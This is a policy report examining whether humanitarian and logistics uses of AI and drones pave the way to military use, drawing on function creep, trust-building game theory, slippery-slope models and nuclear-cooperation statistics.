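# Humanitarian and logistics AI as a first step toward military use

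## What the question is and how a case can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) is often first used for work that few people oppose. Software grades the damage to buildings after an earthquake, plans food deliveries or predicts when an engine will need repair, and drones carry medicine to places without roads. Armed forces want most of the same abilities. A benign first application is an early use of a technology that its makers or users present as helping people or moving goods rather than applying force. Some people think cooperation on such harmless tasks builds trust and rules that later hold back harmful uses. Others think it accustoms people and institutions to a capability, so there is less resistance when someone uses it for force.

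The British company Windracers says it set out to deliver humanitarian supplies over long distances to places with little infrastructure. It built the ULTRA, a pilotless cargo aircraft whose bay can hold up to 100 kg of cargo or a set of sensors. According to Wise, in *UK UAV maker reveals its craft in use by Ukrainian armed forces*, the company's chief executive later disclosed that the ULTRA had been carrying supplies and flying intelligence missions for Ukraine's armed forces since 2023. These facts don't establish whether the aid mission eased the aircraft's way into military service or whether an army at war would have taken a long-range cargo drone from any maker.

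### Dual use, function creep and normalisation

EU export law defines dual-use items, including software and technology, as those that can serve both civilian and military purposes (EUR-Lex, *dual use export controls*). *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) describes a shift towards another meaning, which contrasts beneficial purposes with harmful ones. The meanings differ because a use can be military and beneficial, such as a drone rescuing wounded soldiers, or civilian and harmful, such as a fraudster's chatbot. The civil–military meaning is the relevant one here, since this report is about whether humanitarian and logistics AI leads to military use.

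A technology can have potential military uses for decades without any army taking an interest, so a case should be judged by whether anything moves between humanitarian and military settings. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, points out that algorithms, datasets, expertise, procurement models and even categories such as "vulnerability" can pass between humanitarian, police, border and military settings, in both directions.

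Function creep is one form of that movement, in which a system or dataset gradually spreads to purposes beyond those it was accepted for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks small, but together the steps produce a different kind of activity, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it belongs to what the system is for. A register set up to allocate food rations and later used for police checks would be an example. If a company won an army contract because of its relief work and then built the army something new, that would not be function creep, because no existing system changed its purpose.

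The usual legal remedy is purpose limitation, a rule that data or a system may serve only the purpose stated at the start. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, doubts that this rule can prevent function creep. Security agencies often have mandates broad enough to override it, and developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal for these systems. If Kornweitz is right, we learn little about a system's benign beginning from finding that it crept, because a system with a commercial or military beginning would have crept too.

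Normalisation is harder to identify, since almost any change can be described as people getting used to something. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how machine-derived patterns of language take hold, takes a usable test from the philosophy of social norms. A common practice has become a norm when people expect others to follow it, believe that others expect the same of them, and ask for a justification when someone doesn't. By this test, a military system has become normal when commanders have to justify declining to use it, whereas at first they had to justify using it. Researchers can look for that change in approval procedures, procurement documents and what staff still object to.

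### Two claims that could each be false

The trust-building claim is that cooperation on harmless uses creates confidence and rules that later restrain harmful ones. If it is true, there should be cases in which an inspection right, a purpose limit or a company's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models) stopped, delayed or narrowed a military use that a party was seeking. The claim is false if the rules never appear, if the parties drop them the first time they become inconvenient, or if such restraint is just as common between partners who did not start with harmless uses.

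The normalisation claim is that harmless first uses make a capability cheap, familiar and accepted, which reduces resistance to using it for force. There is documentary evidence that some planners hoped for something like this. *Domesticating the Drone* (Boucher, 2014) traces the European Commission's consultations on civil drones from 2009 to the roadmap of 2013. Participants repeatedly named benefits to the military drone sector as a motive for developing civil drones. The roadmap raised the concern that citizens saw drones as "killing machines", and advised the industry to stress humanitarian operations rather than military and security uses.

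That establishes an intention, which can fail or turn out to be unnecessary. *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’*, a focus-group study of civil drones, found little evidence that participants thought of drones as "killing machines". When military drones came up, participants tended to regard them as lifesaving. A humanitarian image could do little to reduce resistance that was already so low. Engineers, regulators and legislators may object where the public does not, but the finding shows one clear way the claim could be wrong. The claim is also wrong if objections stay as strong after years of harmless use, or if armies adopt a capability just as fast where no such use came first.

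Both claims can be true. Two governments might learn to trust each other through joint relief work while their publics get accustomed to the drones involved. If the benign use came first only by coincidence, neither claim may be true.

### Three sequences

Discussions of dual use tend to assume that a technology begins in civilian life and that armies adopt it later, which is often true of AI. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) points out that most of the interesting advances now happen in commercial firms and that armed forces adapt them, whereas GPS went from defence to commerce.

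Drones moved from military to humanitarian use and then back to military use. When the European consultations opened, experts acknowledged that military applications dominated the field. Civil uses were to grow out of that base, and Boucher quotes British defence planners who expected civil breakthroughs to pass rapidly back to the military. The war in Ukraine has produced a faster version of this cycle. *Last-Hope Evacuation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Skyfall, a company known for a heavy drone that bombs Russian positions, has developed another to carry out the wounded. Anyone who starts the history of drones with rescue flights will wrongly conclude that it began harmlessly. Relief work may have made the technology cheaper or more respectable, but it cannot have introduced armies to it.

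Sometimes humanitarian and military uses are pursued at the same time. Longo's report comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch research project whose full name includes drone swarms for "Military and First Responder Operations". According to Aviation Week's *Casualty Evacuation Drone Headed To Ukraine*, the missile maker MBDA was exploring armed variants of an evacuation drone as the aircraft was about to go to Ukraine. In such cases the humanitarian use is not a first step, although a press release that mentions only rescue can make it look like one.

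### Why logistics is an ambiguous beginning

Supply is the most common harmless-sounding starting point, and the least informative. Delivery-planning software takes depots with stock, delivery points with needs, vehicles with limited room, and a cost or risk for each stretch of road. It then looks for the routes with the lowest total cost or risk that serve every point without overloading a vehicle. If point *i* needs an amount *dᵢ* and a lorry holds *Q*, the amounts along that lorry's route must add up to no more than *Q*. The method is the same whether *dᵢ* counts sacks of flour or artillery shells. Ammunition has its own rules on storage and on what may travel together, but the planner enters these as extra constraints in the same program. The overlap extends beyond transport. Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, list logistics, data analysis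 and support for decisions on the use of force as growing uses of machine learning and predictive analysis.

The cargo does not always show whether a delivery is humanitarian or military. Kryzhanivska describes a wounded Ukrainian soldier who survived at a front-line position because drones dropped food there every four to five days, which was both relief and military supply. By contrast, the KARA, a Ukrainian drone priced at about $9,900, can carry smaller attack drones and release them behind the front, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's new drone ferries FPV drones deep behind Russian lines*. It can also relay signals, drop bombs or strike a target itself. The UK government's *UK announces biggest ever drone package for Ukraine to push back Putin* (2026) lists "logistics drones" alongside long-range strike drones in a military aid package, with Windracers among the suppliers.

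Suspicion can do harm even when the software stays the same. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with military and intelligence customers, to streamline its logistics. Kornweitz recounts that Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared retribution from the Assad government, which might think they were supplying data to American agencies. The agency said that Palantir had no access to recipients' personal data, but the workers were still in danger because of what others thought the partnership could become.

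### How far a case went

"It went military" covers too many different uses. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems from weapons to office work and argues that an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) uses a coarser division into support, adversarial action without physical force, and adversarial action with it. It puts help in identifying targets in the last group, alongside lethal autonomous weapons, while Wood and colleagues treat target recommendation as decision support, separate from weapons. It makes sense to separate target recommendation from both intelligence and weapons, since a person may still decide whether to strike. This gives four degrees of military use: support, intelligence, target recommendation and weapons.

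| Degree | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supply and support | Moves, stores, repairs or administers for a force | Planning deliveries to a front-line unit |
| 2. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) | Collects or sorts information for military operations | Finding vehicles in satellite images |
| 3. Target selection | Proposes what to strike, or informs a decision to strike again | Ranking those vehicles for attack |
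| 4. Weapons | Steers or releases force | Guiding a drone over the last stretch to its target |

Battle damage assessment, or judging what a strike has destroyed, belongs to the third degree of the scale. Building damage assessment, the civilian equivalent, compares images from before and after a disaster. It is on the scale only once a military force uses it.

The degree describes how a system is used, so the same software can be at different degrees. Software that counts lorries is at the second degree when the counts go into an intelligence summary, and at the third when staff pass them to the people who plan strikes. A low degree does not mean little harm, because guns need supplies to keep firing. For the ULTRA, the chief executive's statement supports the second degree. Windracers also advertises precision payload drops without specifying the payload, and *Windracers Ultra Long-Range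 Heavy Lift Drone* notes that the aircraft's specific role in Ukraine has not been disclosed.

### Five questions for every case

1. Which use came first? An idea, a trial and a regular service can have three different dates. Windracers conceived its aircraft for aid, and Ukraine's forces had it in 2023, while Windracers gave early 2025 as the start of its aid flights in Africa with the charity Aviation Sans Frontières. Dates of operation are better evidence than a founding story.
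2. What carried over? It may be hardware, a trained model, data, a contract or only a reputation. The answer decides which safeguard could have mattered. Export controls can catch hardware and software, and purpose limitation can catch data. No control list includes a good name earned in disaster relief.
3. How long did the change take? Habits and expectations need time to form, so a switch within months points away from normalisation and towards a buyer who was already waiting. A gap of ten years leaves room for normalisation, and for many other causes.
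4. What set it off? A war, a new owner, a lapsed grant or a changed rule may explain the timing without any help from the benign start.
5. Would it have happened anyway? This is the hardest to answer, and the other four mostly serve it. The best evidence is a comparison with armies that got the same capability from makers with no humanitarian past. Skyfall came to lifting people from building bombers, which suggests that Ukraine would have had heavy cargo drones regardless. But Skyfall's evacuation drone promises at least 15 km one way, and the newer ULTRA about 2,000 km, so the comparison says little about long-range supply.

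### Selection on the outcome

Cases like these get noticed because they turned military, while projects that stayed civilian get little attention. Choosing cases by how they ended is selection on the outcome, and it can suggest a pattern where none exists. Suppose that 1,000 projects began in relief work and 20 of them later served an army, and that 20 of 1,000 comparable projects with ordinary commercial beginnings did the same. Starting in relief work would have made no difference, but someone who looked only at the first 20 could conclude that it had. Judging whether there is a pattern requires comparing the rate of military use among all projects that began in humanitarian or logistics work with the rate among similar projects that did not.

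Few researchers have counted anything close to this. Schmid and colleagues collected 5,365 patents from EU countries, published between 2008 and mid-2018, in the classes for AI techniques and for weapons and ammunition. The 724 that cited other patents contained 2,438 citations, none of which linked the AI class with the weapons classes. This is a useful but narrow check on the impression that civilian AI flows steadily into weapons, because armed forces keep many inventions secret and a planning or image-analysis tool may not fall into a weapons class. The data also predate most of the current military interest in AI.

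*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) suggests the opposite. It covers three decades of research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and the patents that drew on it, more than 40,000 documents in all. For each institution, country or subfield, most of the papers that patents later used were used in surveillance patents. This rate leaves out papers that no patent used, and much surveillance is civilian. The two results are compatible because the other study looked for weapons, the fourth degree, while this one looked for the extraction of data about people, which is closest to the second.

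Selection bias also hides evidence for the trust-building claim. When a rule works, a company declines a contract or a ministry drops a plan, and outsiders often never hear of it. Even a careful list of known cases will therefore include too few refusals relative to conversions to military use.

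## Why a harmless start might build trust, or lower the barrier to force

Hardly anyone has counted how often relief projects become military ones, so it matters whether there is a good reason to expect a harmless start to affect what follows. Several theories offer one. Most predate the current interest in AI and come from the study of international organisations or law.

### Cooperation that spreads

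The oldest version of the trust-building claim is functionalism, a theory of international order that the political scientist David Mitrany set out in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Mitrany thought that people in different countries share practical needs, such as transport or health care, and that an agency serving only one of these needs could work across a border before anyone had settled the larger political disputes. As such agencies multiplied, he expected frontiers to lose their meaning. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which manages a river system across several American states. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, notes that his ideas later influenced the founding of some of the United Nations' social and economic agencies.

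Mitrany also gave companies a large role, and advised the multinational Unilever from 1943 until he retired in 1960. According to Rosenboim, he expected public bodies to first borrow cooperative methods from business and later regulate it. A relief contract between a software company and a ministry could work similarly if its clauses on data and access for flood response later became the ministry's general rules.

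Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s and gave politics a larger role in explaining how cooperation grows. In the process known as spillover, governments that pool coal and steel soon find that differences in freight rates distort the common market, so they come under pressure to deal with transport too. Firms, unions and officials who gain from the joint body start taking their demands to it rather than to their national governments. If cooperation on AI followed this pattern, two governments that share flood maps would need a common data format, then a rule about who may see the images, then an office to settle disputes. That office might eventually handle disputes about military satellites.

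The last step is doubtful. Both governments want flood relief to go well, but in security one side's gain is often the other's loss, so a government may want to keep a gap in the arrangements. Stanley Hoffmann made this objection to Haas in the 1960s, arguing that states would pool economic matters but hold on to defence and diplomacy. In 1954, two years after the Coal and Steel Community began work, the French parliament refused to ratify a treaty for a European army. In *International functionalism and democracy*, Theiler (2022) reports a related criticism, that functionalists underestimated how strongly governments and publics would resist handing powers to international experts.

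Theiler agrees that Mitrany was naive to think experts could settle priorities without dispute, but argues that functionalism doesn't depend on their doing so, since an agency designed around one function can do useful work while its members disagree. This is a fair defence of the agency, but it gives less support to the claim that cooperation builds trust, because a relief body may survive its members' quarrels by staying out of them.

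Spillover can also lead to the use of force. Shared maps, formats and liaison staff would help two allies plan air strikes as well as flood relief. So the spread of cooperation does not by itself show that trust has grown or that anyone has accepted a limit.

### What a harmless act can prove

Game theorists ask more narrowly what one party can learn about another from seeing it cooperate. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. An act builds trust only if an untrustworthy party would stand to lose by it. A party is trustworthy here if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and trust is the probability that the other side is trustworthy.

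Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the cost matters. Let *p* be the trust before an act, *a* the probability that a trustworthy partner would perform it, and *b* the probability that an untrustworthy partner would. Trust after the act is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company thinks there is an even chance (*p* = 0.5) that a defence ministry will respect limits on the company's software. The ministry joins a relief project. A trustworthy ministry would do that with probability 0.95 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.90, since relief work demands little and looks good. Trust rises to 0.475 / 0.925, or about 0.51. Suppose instead that the ministry lets outside inspectors see everything it does with the software. A trustworthy ministry would accept this with probability 0.8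 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2, so trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Act | Trustworthy partner does it | Untrustworthy partner does it | Trust if the partner does it | Trust if the partner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining relief work | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Costly restraint | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, refusing to join relief work is stronger evidence about a ministry's trustworthiness than joining it. Even if every relief mission were independent evidence, it would take 26 of them to match one act of restraint that required a sacrifice. But the missions would not be independent, because an untrustworthy ministry that joined one for a reason such as good publicity would probably join the next for the same reason.

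The act can also require too great a sacrifice. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model as a game in which two players meet twice. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner who cooperates, while an untrustworthy player gets 1 and 2. Either type gets −1 for cooperating with a partner who does not, and 0 if neither cooperates. The first meeting has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight *α*.

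An untrustworthy player can exploit its partner at once, or cooperate in the first meeting in order to exploit it in the second. Suppose that trustworthy players cooperate at first and continue only with partners who did the same. Let *p* be the chance that a partner is trustworthy, and *α* the importance of the first meeting relative to the second. Exploiting at once then yields 2*αp* on average, while waiting yields *α*(2*p* − 1) + 2*p*, so exploiting at once yields more when *α* is greater than 2*p*. If *p* is one third, cooperation in the first meeting is good evidence of trustworthiness only when that meeting matters between two-thirds and twice as much as the second, because untrustworthy players will pretend if it matters less and trustworthy players won't take the risk if it matters more.

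The lower limit rises with trust, reaching four-thirds when trust is two-thirds, because a player whom others already trust has more to gain by waiting. An army with a good reputation in relief work would have to risk more to prove anything further.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. When the first meeting mattered a fifth as much as the second, a cooperative move was weak evidence of trustworthiness, because trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of such moves. Their share rose to nearly 85% when the first meeting mattered twice as much as the second. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first meeting had moderate stakes, as the model predicts.

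But the players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second meeting 60–80% of the time, even after a first meeting with middling stakes. Results from students playing for a dollar may not apply to defence ministries, but distrust reduced cooperation more than predicted even under conditions that favoured the theory, with known odds and payoffs.

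Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, think the useful middle range rarely exists. Relief work usually falls short of it because it requires too little sacrifice, which is a problem for disaster diplomacy, the hope that helping each other after disasters will reconcile hostile governments. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) partly answer this problem in *Costly Concealment*. Their model shows that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative, which earlier work had assumed a hostile state could do without sacrificing anything. If hiding hostile plans does require sacrifice, a long relief partnership could be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a single mission. Even an act that requires sacrifice may fail to persuade the people who matter, though. In survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 nuclear deal with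 Iran, *Price of Peace* (2020) found that the people most likely to change their beliefs were those who least needed reassurance.

### When someone has already paid for the platform

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case in which decision A, which a person may like, materially raises the chance that others will make decision B, which that person opposes. A and B don't have to be similar, and nobody has to change their mind, because A may raise the chance of B just by making B less expensive.

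Suppose a defence ministry is considering software that picks out targets in drone images. The numbers are again invented. The platform, meaning the aircraft, data links and basic software, costs 100. The targeting add-on costs 15, and the ministry values targeting at 40. If the ministry had to buy the platform just for targeting, it would spend 115 for something it values at 40, so it would refuse. But if the platform has already been paid for through relief work, the ministry would spend only 15, so it would accept even though it values targeting no more than before.

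The relief work changes the decision only if the value of targeting lies between 15 and 115. Below 15, the ministry would not buy the add-on. An army at war might value targeting at 200 and would buy the whole system even if no one had used it to deliver medicine first. The lower cost of adding targeting therefore matters most for buyers with a moderate interest in it, usually in peacetime.

The example changes if the ministry plans ahead. If relief is worth only 90, neither relief nor targeting justifies the platform alone, but together they are worth 130 and cost 115. A ministry that sees this will buy the platform for relief because it already has targeting in mind, so the relief work is not the cause of the later targeting. The European drone consultations that Boucher studied are closer to this case, because participants already had military benefits in mind.

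When the public or a parliament decides, the lower cost can also change the result of the vote. In Volokh's hypothetical example, a town considers putting cameras on its street lamps. Of the voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each of the last two groups think any system costs too much. Basic cameras therefore win with 56%, while the full system would get only 42%. Once the cameras are up, most of the money has been spent, and face recognition and archiving pass with 60%, so the voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the outcome they most dislike.

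A first decision can make later ones easier in ways other than saving money. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers it would give the government. A relief project might give an army images of a region, drones, trained crews and an agreement for sharing data. The experience may be easy to overlook, but early mistakes make people reluctant to expand a new system, and a few years of relief flights would let the operators correct those mistakes where the stakes are low.

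Buyers can also raise the cost of an unwanted use on purpose. Volokh mentions buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology that use would need. If a design choice raised the price of the targeting add-on from 15 to 45, the ministry in the example would reject it again, but only while it still valued the add-on at about 40.

### How a first use changes opinion

Decision A can also change what people think is right. Volokh argues that people who lack the time to study a question often treat the law as evidence, assuming that if the government permits something, it probably has good reasons. This is sometimes sensible, but it makes the next, similar proposal easier to accept. Volokh expects the effect to be larger where people have no strong views, trust the institutions involved and regard the subject as complicated. Military image analysis is complicated enough for many people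 to defer to experts. Volokh offers these conditions as plausible conjectures, and experiments on attitudes are better evidence of whether they hold.

People may draw a broader lesson from the first use than its supporters intended. A red-light camera could be taken to show that police may record offenders, or that they may record anything in public. Years later, people may have forgotten the original debate, and supporters of a new measure can choose the broader principle. Likewise, a drone that searches for flood survivors could set a precedent for finding people in danger, or for tracking people from the air without their consent.

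People can tolerate small changes without any such lesson. They ignore each one because it seems too minor to be worth their time, and later find that the changes have added up to a large one. Objecting to each step can also make a person look petty. A relief drone might get a better camera one year, software that counts people the next, and a link to an army's network the year after. An engineer who would have refused to build the final system may never see a single step that seems worth objecting to.

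Winning one vote can give a policy's supporters political momentum, because legislators and donors may expect them to win the next and join them. A successful relief programme could give a defence AI office similar momentum by providing results to show at budget time, even if those results are weak evidence about targeting. The office's opponents would then have reason to oppose the relief programme too. Volokh suggests a compromise that gives each side something, so that neither looks like the clear winner. A parliament could fund relief drones in the same bill that restricts their military use.

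### Function creep and undebated norms

Bert-Jaap Koops's *The concept of function creep* explains why small steps are hard to judge. It relates function creep to older ideas about technology and policy, including ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to reverse, and reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the tools they have. Koops's main point is that a change can look linear when it is not. Suppose an agency uses software to find collapsed bridges in images taken after an earthquake. It then uses the software to route army relief convoys, then all army convoys, and finally to check which bridges are still standing after an air strike. The software analyses the images in the same way at each stage, but by the end its results help commanders decide whether to bomb a bridge again.

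Someone who calls this function creep is describing the change and, in Koops's account, also calling for debate about it. The term is therefore useful for objecting to the change but less useful for explaining it, because it leaves out who wanted the change and why nobody stopped it. Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute criticises Koops's definition for locating creep in the technical properties of a system, and attributes it to political entanglement as well. The criticism is reasonable, since bridge software moves into a targeting office only if somebody asks for it and somebody else agrees.

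International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss have argued that military practice can create norms without open debate. When armed forces design and use weapons in a certain way for long enough, that way comes to be seen as appropriate, even if no treaty or parliament approved it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, applies the argument to human control over the use of force. Many governments endorse human control in principle, but few have specified how much is enough. Bode argues that decades of practice have been setting that standard.

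Air defence is the longest-running example. From the 1960s, designers automated more of the work because they thought people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. In the French Crotale system, software handles detection and tracking, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. People formally stayed in charge, but their task became harder because they sat idle for long periods and then had seconds to decide.

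Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking, extended the pattern. Many appear to have an unused ability to attack without human approval, and Bode expects that someone will eventually use it in a war. Software that supports targeting decisions brings the change into earlier stages of planning. Bode thinks states have come to accept reduced human control as appropriate without setting out to do so.

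Bode's argument explains well how a standard can fall without anyone voting to lower it, but it has two weaknesses as support for the normalisation claim. First, all of Bode's cases began as military systems, so if practice lowered the standard, it did so without any earlier use in disaster relief or medical delivery. The closest they come to a harmless start is that the early systems shot down incoming missiles, which few people oppose. Second, Bode infers the norm mostly from the practice. Armed forces might use these systems because they are fast, without believing that such use is proper. Telling the difference would require evidence that officers or governments have to justify keeping more human control than others do.

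### Whether a stopping point can hold

None of these mechanisms makes the later use inevitable. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a legal study of slippery slopes, says that one step makes the next more likely, but not necessarily highly likely. Anyone who predicts that relief uses will lead to force therefore has to explain why people who accept the first use won't stop before the second. Pointing out that a boundary would be hard to define is not enough, because governments manage to allow kitchen knives while banning some other blades.

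Volokh's own model includes a case in which the first step doesn't lead to the next. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want basic cameras and 30% want face recognition, and everyone prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme. The moderates can vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to block face recognition. The slide requires people who reject the whole project at first but, once the platform exists, would rather use it fully than partly. For a relief drone, it therefore matters how many opponents of an armed version object only to the price, because a cheap add-on won't win over those who object on principle.

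Volokh argues that the people who decide on a first step may not be the ones who decide on the next. This is his answer to a common reply to slippery-slope worries, that if we can stop now, we can stop later. An aid agency and a group of engineers might approve a relief system, and a defence ministry under a different government might decide its next use. His argument is convincing where control can change hands, but weaker where the first group keeps a veto, for example because the company runs the model on its own servers and can cut off access.

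A first use can also make the later one less likely, as Volokh acknowledges. Aid workers who depend on being seen as neutral may become an organised group with a reason to resist military use, and engineers who joined to do rescue work may refuse other projects. Rejecting the first use can also do harm. People who would otherwise welcome a drone that delivers blood may block it because they fear it will lead to military use, leaving patients without the blood they need.

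Volokh's remedy is a firm legal limit on the later use, so that cautious people can support the earlier one. An enforceable ban on using a relief drone for targeting would likewise let them support the drone. Accepting the ban would also be evidence of a ministry's intentions, in Kydd's sense, because a ministry that secretly wanted the drone for targeting would have much more to lose by accepting.

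### What the theories predict

| Theory | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism and spillover | Joint relief bodies take on neighbouring tasks and later agree rules for military ones | Cooperation grows within relief but stops at defence |
| Reassurance | Restraint follows inspections or other costly commitments, while cheap relief work changes little | Partners who shared only cheap relief work show just as much restraint |
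| Lowered cost | Armies reuse the relief platform, data or staff, and buyers with a moderate need adopt most | Armies with no relief platform adopt just as often |
| Changed attitudes | Objections weaken among people without strong views, and advocates cite the relief use as a precedent | Opinion stays put after years of relief use |
| Small changes and function creep | Many minor extensions, each with little review, lead to a different kind of use | One open decision authorises the military use |
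| Political momentum | A relief success brings new allies and money to the people who then propose military use | The military proposal comes from people with no stake in the relief work |
| Norms from practice | Official standards come after use and match it | States agree a standard first and change their systems to meet it |

Timing helps to separate the theories, because a lower price can change a decision within one budget year, while attitudes and norms take longer to shift. What carried over is also evidence. Cost is the more likely explanation if an army takes over the aircraft and crews, whereas attitudes or momentum are more likely if it buys different equipment and cites the relief work in parliament.

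Wars make the theories harder to test, because an invasion makes targeting more valuable and weakens objections at the same time. But war is also the hardest test of reassurance, because a ministry then has more to lose by keeping a limit it accepted in peacetime.

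## Statistics from civil nuclear cooperation

Nuclear technology is the best-measured case of peaceful help that might lead to military use. In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share their knowledge for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries through the Atoms for Peace programme, generally in return for a promise of peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks such promises and also provides technical help.

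Researchers can identify which countries received civil nuclear help and which built nuclear weapons, because governments sign dated agreements, power reactors are too big to hide, and most countries that built a weapon eventually tested one. The records also cover countries that accepted help and never sought a bomb, and countries that sought one without much help, so a study doesn't have to start from cases where help preceded a weapons program.

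Nuclear weapons came before nuclear power. The United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945, nine years before the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. The statistics can only test whether peaceful help made countries without a bomb more likely to acquire one.

### India's research reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor, CIRUS, near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. CIRUS started up in 1960. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and in the 1960s India built a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), India justified such facilities by pointing to its nuclear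 energy programme. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful.

Peaceful help clearly came first, and the reactor, heavy water and trained staff carried over to the weapons program. But in the fourteen years between the reactor's start and the test, India lost a border war with China and China tested a bomb, so India had reasons unrelated to Canadian aid for wanting one. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a larger plutonium-producing reactor it had built itself. This suggests that a refusal in 1956 would have delayed the test rather than prevented it, although India's engineers had learned a good deal from CIRUS by 1985.

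The test led to stricter rules. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States restricted its nuclear exports to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. These rules were a response to a broken promise, not a result of trust built through cooperation. They had little effect on India at first. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign-policy aims took priority.

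### Peaceful aid and the odds of a bomb

One country's history can't show whether peaceful nuclear aid usually makes weapons programmes more likely. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

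Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction, because the effect of one factor varies with the level of another. In simplified form, a model with an interaction gives each country a score for each year,

*β₀* + *β₁A* + *β₂T* + *β₃AT* + other factors,

where *A* is the number of agreements, *T* is the level of threat, and a higher score means a higher chance of starting a weapons programme. One more agreement adds *β₁* + *β₃T* to the score. If *β₃* is positive, the same research reactor matters more in a country with a hostile neighbour than in a safe one.

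The effect's dependence on threats fits the lowered-cost theory, since a government under threat may pursue nuclear weapons once it has the equipment and trained people. It would be less clear why threats matter if aid worked mainly by making such weapons seem more acceptable.

Fuhrmann found that even seemingly innocuous help, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying research or power reactors, raised the likelihood that a country would seek and acquire nuclear weapons. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. If that is right, an export rule that stops only obviously military equipment would miss part of the problem, because people keep their skills whatever happens to the equipment.

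Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a higher risk of nuclear proliferation among countries that received IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. The association remained even though the IAEA also inspects how countries use its help. Much of the agency's other aid goes to fields such as medicine and farming, and this result doesn't suggest that such aid carries the same risk.

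The largest estimate concerns much more dangerous transfers. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) defines sensitive assistance as help with designing or building a nuclear weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could produce such material. Reactors and scientific exchanges don't count. In Kroenig's model, sensitive assistance has a coefficient of 2.093, so it multiplies a country's risk of acquiring a bomb at a given time by exp(2.093), or about 8.1. A country that had received such help therefore ran a risk 711% higher than a country with the same wealth, industry, rivalries and other measured characteristics. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, the risk was 338% higher for those with sensitive assistance.

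Those percentages are based on few countries. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig removed each of these three in turn, and it grew to more than 1,200% after he matched recipients with the most similar non-recipients. But matching can only balance measured factors, and no dataset measures how much each government wanted nuclear weapons.

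Sensitive assistance is not a benign first application. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. An AI company that gave an army finished targeting software would be doing something similar. Kroenig's study supports the view that weapons technology helps countries get weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether flood maps or medical deliveries lead to military use.

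### Power reactors that did not lead to weapons

Miller examined nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors that produce electricity or are being built to do so. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such a programme and never took important steps towards a bomb. They include Japan, Finland, Ukraine, and East and West Germany, all of which had reason to worry about their neighbours.

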